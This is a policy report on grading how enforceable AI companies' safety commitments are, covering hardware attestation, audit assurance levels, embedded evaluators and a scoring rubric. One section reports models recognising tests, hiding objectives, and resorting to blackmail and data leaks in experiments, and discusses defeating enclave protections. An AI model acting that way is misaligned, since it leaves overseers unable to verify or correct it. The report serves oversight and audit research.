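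Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for any agent, even a malicious one, and have checked the work with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The result holds only if the proof checker and the Airlock work correctly and the descriptions of what each tool does are accurate. The parties can use attestation to confirm which Airlock software is running. The hotel ratings come from an AI model whose verdict the parties agree to accept, so the contract guarantees that the hotel has a recorded rating of 7, but not that it is pleasant.

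An AI company could use such a contract to promise that its agent will never send a customer's files to a destination that isn't on an approved list. If a third party hosted the Airlock, the company couldn't quietly switch it off. The method is much less useful for a pledge about releasing models, since the company's managers decide on releases and don't have to submit proofs to anyone.

### What works now and what needs research

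*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness, from currently deployable to speculative. The ratings date from April and are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret or commercial projects may be further along. The table lists some of these mechanisms and adds two that Ansari did not rate.

| Mechanism | What it could support | Ansari's rating | Current state |
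|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Counting chips and looking for tampering | Currently deployable | Takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous |
| Location checks by timed reply | Finding chips that have moved | Near-term | Congress is considering a requirement |
| Attestation with commercial enclaves | Claims about what one machine runs | Near-term | On sale, with speed tests on eight GPUs |
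| Attestation of training work to a regulator | Claims about a whole training run | Requires research and development | Nvidia is extending enclaves to full racks |
| Counting operations on the chip | Limits on the size of training runs | Requires research and development | No working prototype |
| Guarantee processors | Binding commitments | Requires research and development | Designs only |
| Approval of a training run by several parties | Preventing one party from starting alone | Speculative | No prototype |
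| Attestable audits | Proof that a model passed a test | Not rated | Prototype with a small model |
| Proof-carrying contracts | Limits on an agent's actions | Not rated | Published code and proofs for one agent under one contract |

Ansari identified the lack of multi-GPU support as the main limitation of enclaves on AI chips. Asad and Grunseid's tests show that this limitation no longer applies within one machine, but the tests did not cover connections between machines, which a frontier training run needs.

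Binding commitments are much further off. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add guarantee processors to their leading designs, and that the new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work in earnest. Adding a device to existing chips or changing their built-in software would be faster, but either would be easier to defeat. Deployment by 2027, the target in the 2025 papers, now looks very unlikely.

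A company can't implement most of these mechanisms alone. Ansari judges that enclaves suit a self-regulating industry, but that mechanisms requiring new hardware or cooperation between firms are effectively unavailable to it. Even a change to a chip's built-in software usually needs the manufacturer's signature. A grader can therefore give credit today for a claim that an independent verifier has checked by attestation, but shouldn't treat a company's support for research on guarantee processors as a technical guarantee.

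### The case against relying on hardware

Sokolov admits that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". Outsiders no longer have to trust the AI company, but they have to trust the chip maker, which vouches for the keys and could build in a secret weakness. This is still an improvement when the chip maker has no stake in the AI company's promise. The improvement is smaller for a company like Google, which designs many of its own AI chips and would in effect be vouching for itself.

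*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* offers several remedies. Experts from rival countries could examine an open design, or each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would work only when both processors agreed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. Examining one in a thousand would give them a 63 percent chance of catching at least one doctored device if there were 1,000, but only a 1 percent chance if there were ten. Random inspection is therefore useful for enforcing limits on training, which a cheat could break only with many doctored devices, but it does little to keep a model's weights secure, since one compromised device might be enough to extract them.

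Enclaves also have a poor security record. Ansari lists several attacks on Intel's SGX, an early enclave system, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Commercial enclaves mainly protect customers from other customers and from the cloud provider's software, and generally don't claim to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A company trying to break its own commitment would control the building where the hardware is kept and have no time limit. Petrie and Aarne describe one physical attack, in which someone disturbs a chip's voltage as it checks a signature, so that it accepts unauthorised software.

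Ansari replies that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating cost more than compliance for ordinary companies and criminals, and leaves traces when a government cheats. He expects commercial firms to look mainly for software flaws, which existing techniques can in principle address. That may underestimate a leading AI company, which has far more money and engineering skill than most criminals. But a company would need many employees to help modify thousands of chips, and any of them could report it. Verifiers can also stop accepting reports from software with a known flaw, although that doesn't repair a flaw in the chip itself.

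A more basic problem is that a rule has to be precise enough for a machine to check. Hardware can count operations, identify data and confirm that a test took place, but nobody knows how to write "this model is safe" as a rule it could check. Companies can bind themselves to a measurable substitute, but it may become a worse measure of the danger over time. Developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability, so a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow more capable models each time the company renewed it. They can also train a small model to imitate a large one, or improve an existing model, typically with less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it. A rule based on the result of T would follow the model's abilities more closely, but only as well as T measures them.

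A rule that a company can't revoke may turn out to be wrong. Anthropic came to regard its promise to pause as a mistake and withdrew it. If its chips had enforced the promise, the company would have had to wait for the lock to expire, even if the delay had made things worse. The simplest safeguard is a short lock, but then the company is free again after 90 days unless it renews, and only its word commits it to renewing. The designs also let a rule change early if enough people whom the company named in advance agree, so errors can be fixed without leaving the decision to the company. Those people would need to be independent, or the company could arrange its own release.

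## Assurance levels: how much evidence an outsider has

A safeguard can be strong even when outsiders have almost no evidence that it works. OpenAI may have cut its training clusters off from the internet very well, but the public has only the company's word for that. Outsiders can also have excellent evidence that a safeguard is weak, as when anyone can read a voluntary pledge and see that the company is free to delete it. A single score for both strength and evidence might rate these two cases the same, even though the clusters need outside inspection while the pledge needs a penalty for dropping it.

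An assurance level is a step on a scale of how much evidence supports a claim and how far an outsider can rely on it. Engineers and accountants have used related scales for decades, but some of them don't separate evidence from strength.

### What engineers and accountants grade

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, separates a product's security claims from how thoroughly they are checked. The vendor lists the threats its product should resist and the security functions it has. An independent laboratory then checks those claims at one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). At EAL1, the laboratory mainly tests whether the product behaves as specified. At EAL4, it also studies the design and some of the source code. At EAL7, the vendor must describe the design in formal mathematics and prove key properties of it.

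A higher assurance level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, which does not imply that the product resists attack better. Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against a set of requirements that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent, so the certificate was good evidence only that the product met those modest requirements.

Each Safety Integrity Level (SIL) sets how reliably a safety function has to work. The levels come from IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The standard has one set of reliability bands for functions that a plant needs at most once a year, and another for functions it needs more often or all the time.

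| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or constant use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For parts that wear out, engineers can estimate these rates from records of past failures. Software fails because someone made a mistake in it, so the standard instead prescribes design and testing methods that get stricter at each level. The main criticism of integrity levels is that following a process does not establish a failure rate. A team can use every method recommended for SIL 3 and still not know whether its software fails less than once in ten million hours.

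Testing can rarely supply the missing number. If a system fails at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is

e^(−λ*t*)

which falls to about 5 percent when *t* = 3/λ. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ therefore takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred machines could manage that in four months. The SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

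Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn AI companies against the opposite mistake of relying on test results and neglecting the process. They examine safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their view, most work on safety cases for frontier AI treats a model as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at release. Aircraft engineers instead point to the decisions they made throughout development, and testing is only one part of their argument. A safety case that a company writes at the end of development can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company had already decided.

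Financial auditors use a simpler scale. For limited assurance, they mostly ask questions and look for figures that don't fit, then report that they noticed nothing wrong. Reasonable assurance takes far more work, because they must test records and controls until they can state a positive opinion, though still not a certain one. For the pledge about test T, a limited assurance report might say, "We saw no sign that the company released a model that failed T." A reasonable assurance report would say, "In our opinion, the company ran T on every model it released, and none failed."

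### Four levels for frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. Like the Common Criteria levels, they rate the evidence, so an auditor working at a high level could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

The higher levels are meant to rule out what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. For example, a company might run T on its main model but not on a version it adapted for one customer, or it might loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still help when other software splits the request into harmless-looking steps. A company can also protect its public service well while leaving the model's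 weights exposed on an internal server.

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | Readiness forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems, internal records and staff across the company | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
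| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. The last two dates assumed that large investments would begin soon.

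At AAL-1, auditors can switch a system's filters on and off and read the model's reasoning. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between the company's policy and its documents. They accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, so they can't detect deliberate concealment, secret training runs or abilities that only skilled prompting would bring out. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. Some other industries would not call such a short engagement an audit.

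AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read its decision records, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness, selective reporting of good results, and differences between policy and practice. It can still miss sophisticated fraud and problems in areas the auditors didn't sample. An auditor at this level might conclude that the company's test results were reproducible and that it had followed its release procedure for one model. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an outsider could say with some confidence that the company had kept its pledge about T for a given release.

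At AAL-3, auditors follow training runs and releases as they happen and can read internal messages about safety. They should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the company's computing records are good enough. They could be fooled by tampered monitoring equipment, compromised chips or several parties working together. They might report that they had seen every major training run and that the computing records ruled out a hidden one above an agreed size.

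At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is actively trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would inspect its sites without warning, use attestation to check its hardware, and pay rewards to employees who reported unrecorded computing. These measures should reveal even small hidden training runs, unless the company used an entirely new method of evasion or exploited an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Auditors could then confirm, for example, that a company had respected a limit on training models for dangerous tasks. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

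They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-2 audit would cost about as much as California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, and far less than training a frontier model.

An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to state the model version and settings it covers, and to expire when those change materially. They also want auditors to assume the worst about anything a company refuses to show them without good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do.

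### What had happened by December 2026

AAL-1 was already familiar. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outsiders have evaluated early versions of its models since GPT-4, and tested GPT-5 for skills such as deception, long-running autonomous work and hacking. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a nearly finished model comes too late. Such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

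Early in 2026, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they themselves used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies rather than single models, which is closer to AAL-2, but the companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

The next step was to put evaluators inside the companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings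 of models.

The table compares three of these arrangements, using details from Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

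| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
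| Company's control over the report | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz is glad the pilot is happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but agrees that it falls short of what Altman said.

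Apollo Research and OpenAI soon disputed the scope as well. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the limits could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definite finding. Apollo Research had made the right to explain the limits of its work publicly a condition of the pilot. If it had lacked that right, readers might have mistaken a study of one part of one training run for a judgment on the company.

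The forecast for AAL-2 was therefore somewhat optimistic. METR has roughly the right access at Anthropic, but only since October. Access alone is not a finding, so a grader should wait for a report describing what the auditors checked. AAL-3 by early 2027 looks very unlikely, since OpenAI still decides whether to grant its assessors' requests for more access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

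The White House accord and a new Illinois law will increase demand for audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. A grader should check which assurance level an audit reached before giving a company credit for it.

### How independent the auditors are

An auditor who depends on the company may investigate less thoroughly or soften its findings. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, and audit firms from relying heavily on one client or selling clients other services. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. A company's internal audit team doesn't count as independent, however separate it is from the product teams.

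Payment is harder to fix, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still hope that the company will hire it again. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and would require someone other than the company to pay at AAL-3. They also proposed an official body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed.

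An AI auditor can depend on a company for more than money. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. METR says AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens to run them. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment, whose main readers are OpenAI's researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

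In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has.

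Gyges is right that METR can't enforce anything at Anthropic, but an auditor with no power to stop a release can still supply evidence if it can publish what it finds. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical report, outsiders would learn something from that too. The social ties are a more serious problem, because they could soften a report without anyone noticing. They are also hard to avoid while so few people have the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

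Control over publication may matter most, because outsiders see only what the auditor can publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (13 October 2026) reported, citing a Reuters investigation, that both companies had sought a say over what evaluators publish. Two days later, Anthropic announced an arrangement that lets METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Apollo Research and Transluce can likewise explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

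Several of the people who proposed the assurance levels work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already do this kind of assessment. Miles Brundage, who led the paper, founded an institute that promotes independent audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, the institute's donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, where two of the paper's other authors work. These interests are a reason to want other people to test whether the levels work, though they don't make the levels a bad idea.

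### The audit gap

Some claims are hard to verify even for an independent auditor with plenty of time. One example is a company's claim that its model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that the model pursues while concealing it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no test of behaviour can establish this, because a model that always hides its objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

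An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether the model notices the test. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. A test would expose such a model 80 percent of the time if the model didn't realise it was a test, and a model without a hidden objective always passes. After a pass, the chance of a hidden objective falls to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2 percent

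Now suppose a model with a hidden objective recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. It then passes 92 percent of the time, and the same calculation gives about 9 percent, so the auditor learns almost nothing from the pass.

Recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which leading models from several companies, given conflicting goals, resorted to blackmail and leaked data, and could distinguish tests from real use. In its announcement of the pilot, Apollo Research lists this awareness among the three main limitations of testing a finished model and says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that such awareness affects how models behave. If a model suspects a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although the suspicion is not evidence of a hidden objective, since an honest model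 may also notice a test.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They then compare two things for each law or standard: the access that its accepted evidence assumes, and the access that independent evaluators can routinely get. Both fall on a five-step scale:

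1. Behavioural access means sending the model questions and reading its answers.
2. Outside-the-box access adds documents about the model.
3. Grey-box access includes some of the model's internal activity.
4. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the training process.
5. State-embedded access relies on a government's legal powers.

The audit gap is the difference between the access evaluators are assumed to have and the access they actually have. Seth and Sankarapu colour-coded 21 instruments for this gap, including laws, voluntary standards and the companies' own frameworks. Green means no gap, amber means that better access arrangements could close it, and red means that evaluators don't currently have the necessary access at scale. The full table has 16 amber entries and three red ones: California's SB 53, the vetoed SB 1047, and a group of articles in the EU's AI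 Act. A United Nations resolution has no colour. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit that mostly sticks to measurable properties such as bias and robustness, is partly green.

These colours are rough judgments. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text, and they refer to four red entries where their table shows three. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, although it provides for fines. SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act have the same access code but different colours. SB 53 seems to be red because Seth and Sankarapu think it presupposes that a company can show its model has no hidden objective. The law itself only requires a company to have a framework and follow it. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can comply fully while the gap remains, so their result is more useful as a warning against reading too much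 into compliance than as a finding about what the laws require.

The coding is also out of date. It bases available access on the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025 and excludes one-off arrangements, so it doesn't reflect the access METR now has at Anthropic.

To narrow the gap, Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. In one experiment they cite, a linear probe, which is a simple program that reads this activity, caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. They propose a pilot in which an evaluator combines probes with two other methods inside a secure enclave, applies pass marks that the company can't lower, and publishes the result whatever it is. They think the simpler parts would work today on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set wouldn't yet work on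 the largest models. They concede that a probe might give consistent results without tracking what matters, in which case its evidence would be as fragile as evidence from answers alone.

The best reply to their argument is that a company may not need to prove what goals its model has. Under an approach called AI control, developers assume the model could be hostile and design monitoring and limits that would prevent serious harm anyway. An auditor can test those limits by attacking them. Seth and Sankarapu answer that control addresses a different question, because it bounds the risk only while the limits stay in place. They are right, but that dependence on limits helps a grader, because outsiders can check whether a limit is still in place far more easily than they can check a model's goals.

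The audit gap therefore affects some commitments much more than others. With AAL-2 access, an auditor could establish which model took T, what it scored, and whether the company released it. Hidden objectives might make T a poor measure of danger, but the auditor could still tell whether the company kept its pledge. If a company instead promised to release only models with no hidden objectives, nobody could currently confirm this. A grader should then record the evidence as weak, however good the auditor was.

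## Combining the parts into a grade, with worked examples

Lawyers, engineers and auditors have each worked out how to grade one aspect of a commitment, but nobody has published an agreed way to combine the results into an enforcement grade. The procedure below is an illustration. Its questions come from established ideas, but its four-point scale, level descriptions and sample grades are just one possible design, which nobody has tested.

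### Four questions about each commitment

A grader starts by splitting a document into single commitments. Two promises are separate if the company could break one and keep the other. "We will run test T before every release and publish the score within 30 days" is two commitments, because a company could run the test and withhold the score. Hopes and descriptions of past work get no grade, but the grader can list them so readers see how much of the document they fill. The grader also records the exact wording, the date and the source, since a later edit could change the scores.

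Each commitment then gets a score from 0 to 3 on four questions.

| Score | Who can end or break it alone? | Who would notice a breach? | What follows from a breach? | How precise is the definition of a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company's leaders, at once and without telling anyone | Only insiders, who have no protected way to report it | Criticism | Honest readers would disagree about almost any case |
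| 1 | The company's leaders, but they must publish the change or dismantle a working barrier | Outsiders who depend on leaks, protected whistleblowers or the company's own reports | Someone powerful could retaliate, but no rule sets a penalty | Only flagrant cases are clear |
| 2 | The company can disobey, but only an outsider can release it from the commitment | An independent checker, or the public because the breach would be hard to hide | A court, regulator or contract partner can impose a penalty, but it is small or untried | Most cases are clear, but a term or two is open |
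| 3 | Nobody at the company, because an outsider or a device would have to act too | A checker able to catch deliberate concealment | A penalty larger than the likely gain, from an enforcer that has used it, or a device that makes the attempt fail | A stated measurement, limit and scope settle nearly every case |

Who can end or break a commitment is a question of obligation, which here includes hardware because hardware can bind a company without any law. Who would notice a breach is a question of assurance. If the breach would happen out of sight, a score of 2 requires roughly the access of an AAL-2 audit, and a 3 requires AAL-3 or AAL-4. The consequences depend largely on delegation, because a company that sets its own punishment can also waive it.

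The last question is how precise the commitment is. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga and colleagues describe it as a warning sign when two people read the same commitment and reach different conclusions about what the company has promised.

When evidence is missing, the grader can give a range, such as 0 to 2, because a 0 would wrongly suggest that somebody had looked and found nothing.

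### Different rules, different winners

Suppose two companies promise not to release a model that fails T, with different backing.

The first promise is a double-key pledge, which means the company can't release a model until an outside official also approves it. The law sets ruinous fines, which regulators have used before, and the wording is fairly precise. But the official relies on a test score that the company reports and nobody checks. The pledge therefore scores 3 for outside approval, 0 for verification, 3 for penalties and 2 for precision.

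The other is an ordinary legal duty. Only the legislature can remove it, a whistleblower might expose a breach, and a regulator can impose a modest fine. The wording is clear enough to decide only flagrant cases. The scores are 2, 1, 2 and 1.

| Rule | Double-key pledge | Ordinary duty | Which comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 1.5 | Double-key pledge |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 | Ordinary duty |
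| Product of the scores | 0 | 4 | Ordinary duty |
| Number of scores below 2 (fewer is better) | 1 | 2 | Double-key pledge |

When a company wants to escape its commitment, the lowest score is the best guide to how strongly the commitment is enforced. The company could withdraw the commitment, break it secretly, break it openly and accept the consequences, or argue that its conduct was not a breach. Usually it needs only one of these to work. The double-key pledge averages 2.0, but the company can still avoid the fine by reporting a false score and waiting for the official to turn the key.

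The lowest score can mislead when one strong protection makes the others unnecessary. A company that has destroyed every copy of a model can't release it, even if nobody is watching and no law forbids the release. It might score 3, 0, 0 and 3, and a grade of 0 would be absurd. This rule also bunches commitments at the bottom. If scores were spread evenly and independently from 0 to 3, the chance of at least one 0 among four would be

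1 − (3/4)⁴ ≈ 68 percent

so about two-thirds of all commitments would get the worst possible grade.

An average works better for tracking an industry over several years, because an improvement on any question raises it. But averaging gives every step on the scale equal weight, and going from no outside evidence to some may matter far more than going from good evidence to excellent. If the step from 0 to 1 is worth more than three times each later step, the ordinary duty has the higher average too.

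Multiplying makes the most sense for detection and punishment. Suppose a company would gain $20 million by releasing a model that failed T, and a regulator has a 10 percent chance of finding out. The expected fine would exceed that gain only if the full fine were above $200 million. SB 53's maximum for one violation is $1 million, so the expected fine would be $100,000. If the regulator had no chance of finding out, the expected fine would be zero, however large the full fine.

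Alaga and colleagues suggest a similar formula in a footnote to their rubric. A grader would multiply the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight, so that a low score in one category lowers the total. But these weights can't make one category more important than another, because they multiply every framework's total by the same number. Raising a category's score to a power would change how much that category counts, which seems to be what they want.

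No rule for combining scores suits every purpose, so a grader does better to publish all four as a profile, such as 3-0-3-2. A reader who worries about secret breaches can then look at the second number. Readers may still combine the scores in their heads and weight them equally, a drawback that Alaga and colleagues point out for their own rubric. Printing the lowest score beside the profile would at least draw attention to the weakest point.

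### A six-part assessment of AI governance

The closest published relative of this procedure is in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, in which Tony Rost rates six governance arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Rost asks about six things:

- legitimacy, or whether the public reasons for decisions are ones that the people bound by them could accept
- accountability
- corrigibility, or whether outsiders can correct or stop an AI system
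- non-domination, or whether affected people can challenge decisions
- subsidiarity, or whether authority sits at the right level of government
- resilience under stress.

Rost publishes the whole profile and counts the weak ratings but gives no overall score. The table adds an average, counting strong as 3 and failing as 0, to show how the same ratings would combine under other rules.

| Arrangement | Strained or failing ratings, out of six | Lowest rating | Average |
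|---|---|---|---|
| US rules for AI medical devices | 1 | Strained | 2.2 |
| International nuclear inspections | 2 | Strained | 2.0 |
| Risk-scoring software in US criminal sentencing | 3 | Strained | 1.5 |
| EU AI Act | 3 | Strained | 1.5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 | Failing | 1.2 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 | Failing | 0.3 |

Here the count and the average rank the arrangements in the same order, and the lowest rating gives some of them the same grade but doesn't reverse the order. The choice of rule matters most when an arrangement has both very high and very low scores, as the double-key pledge does.

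Rost also uses a weakest-link rule within the accountability dimension. Accountability fails if outsiders get no information, the company answers to no competent body, or nobody can impose consequences. Voluntary commitments fail on all three counts.

Some of Rost's other judgments would not suit an enforcement grade. Rost rates voluntary commitments higher on corrigibility than the UK institute, because companies can correct their own models while the institute can't compel anyone to act. That rating is reasonable in a study of whether anyone can fix a dangerous system. But a company's control over its own model also lets it abandon a promise, so an enforcement grade should give no credit for that control.

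None of the four questions covers legitimacy. Two companies that privately agreed to lock their chips could earn high enforcement scores, even if the public had no say in the rule. Conversely, Rost doesn't rate precision separately, and puts all the leading companies' voluntary commitments in one row. An enforcement grade would distinguish a promise with a date from a vague one, even within a single document.

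### Four cases

The table grades four commitments as of early December 2026. The hardware limit appears twice because its grade depends on exactly what the company promises. The scores are judgments, and another grader could reasonably move several of them by a point.

| Commitment | End or break alone | Notice | Consequences | Precision | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord: hire an external auditor by 31 December | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
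| Pledge about T in a framework under SB 53 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI: no live internet access in frontier training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Hypothetical hardware limit, covering the locked chips only | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| The same hardware, but a promise about all the company's training | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.25 |

**The auditor pledge.** Any of the six companies can leave the accord without asking anyone, which earns a 0. The White House published the list of deadlines in a post on X, as Stan reports, and the list sets no procedure for leaving. A failure to hire an auditor would be fairly hard to hide, because officials and reporters can ask for the auditor's name. That earns a 2, although a stricter grader might give a 1 because no company has to answer.

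The accord scores 1 for consequences because it contains no penalty, although the White House has many ways to punish a company that embarrasses it. The accord sets a precise date but leaves the task vague. Mascellino describes it as a two-page document, including a page of signatures, that calls for an "auditor or evaluator". A company that hired a consultant for a one-week review could say it had complied. Only hiring nobody would be a clear breach, so the accord also scores 1 for precision.

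**The pledge under SB 53.** Suppose a large developer's framework says "We will not release a model that fails test T." The developer can delete the sentence later but has to publish the new version with a justification, so the pledge scores 1 here. It gets another 1 because California protects some whistleblowers but requires no audit. The attorney general can seek a fine, but it is small for such a company and no court has yet imposed one, so the consequences score is 2. Precision gets a 2 if the framework describes T properly but leaves "release" undefined.

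Another sentence in the same framework might read, "We aim to keep improving our safeguards." It would score 0 for precision, and the attorney general would have little basis for a lawsuit.

An annual audit like the one Illinois will require from 2028 could raise the T pledge's notice score to 2. If nothing else changed, the average would rise from 1.5 to 1.75, but the lowest score would stay at 1. A grade based on the lowest score would not reflect this useful reform, which is a good reason to publish the profile.

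OpenAI could lift its internet rule without outside approval, but someone would have to remove barriers that otherwise stay in place, so the rule scores 1 rather than 0. The company's Safety Advisory Group and the board committee above it don't raise the score, because both are internal.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offers its guidelines as initial ones that will evolve. This is candid and sensible for a new field, but it is also a reason not to treat any of OpenAI's current practices as permanent.

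Outsiders would probably learn of a breach only from OpenAI or its staff. The company's disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and OpenAI says it investigates safeguard failures even when they cause no harm. But the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about publishing, according to 日本時事新聞. The notice score is therefore 1. It could rise if embedded assessors gained regular access to the network settings and could publish their findings.

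If OpenAI openly restored internet access, it would face mainly criticism, but if it did so secretly and told the public otherwise, California might treat the statement as misleading. Consequences score 1 as a compromise between these cases, and would score 2 if a court decided that the rule was part of OpenAI's legal framework. Precision scores 2 because whether a machine can reach the internet is mostly a matter of fact, though a grader would still want to know which models count as frontier models and whether training may use saved copies of web pages.

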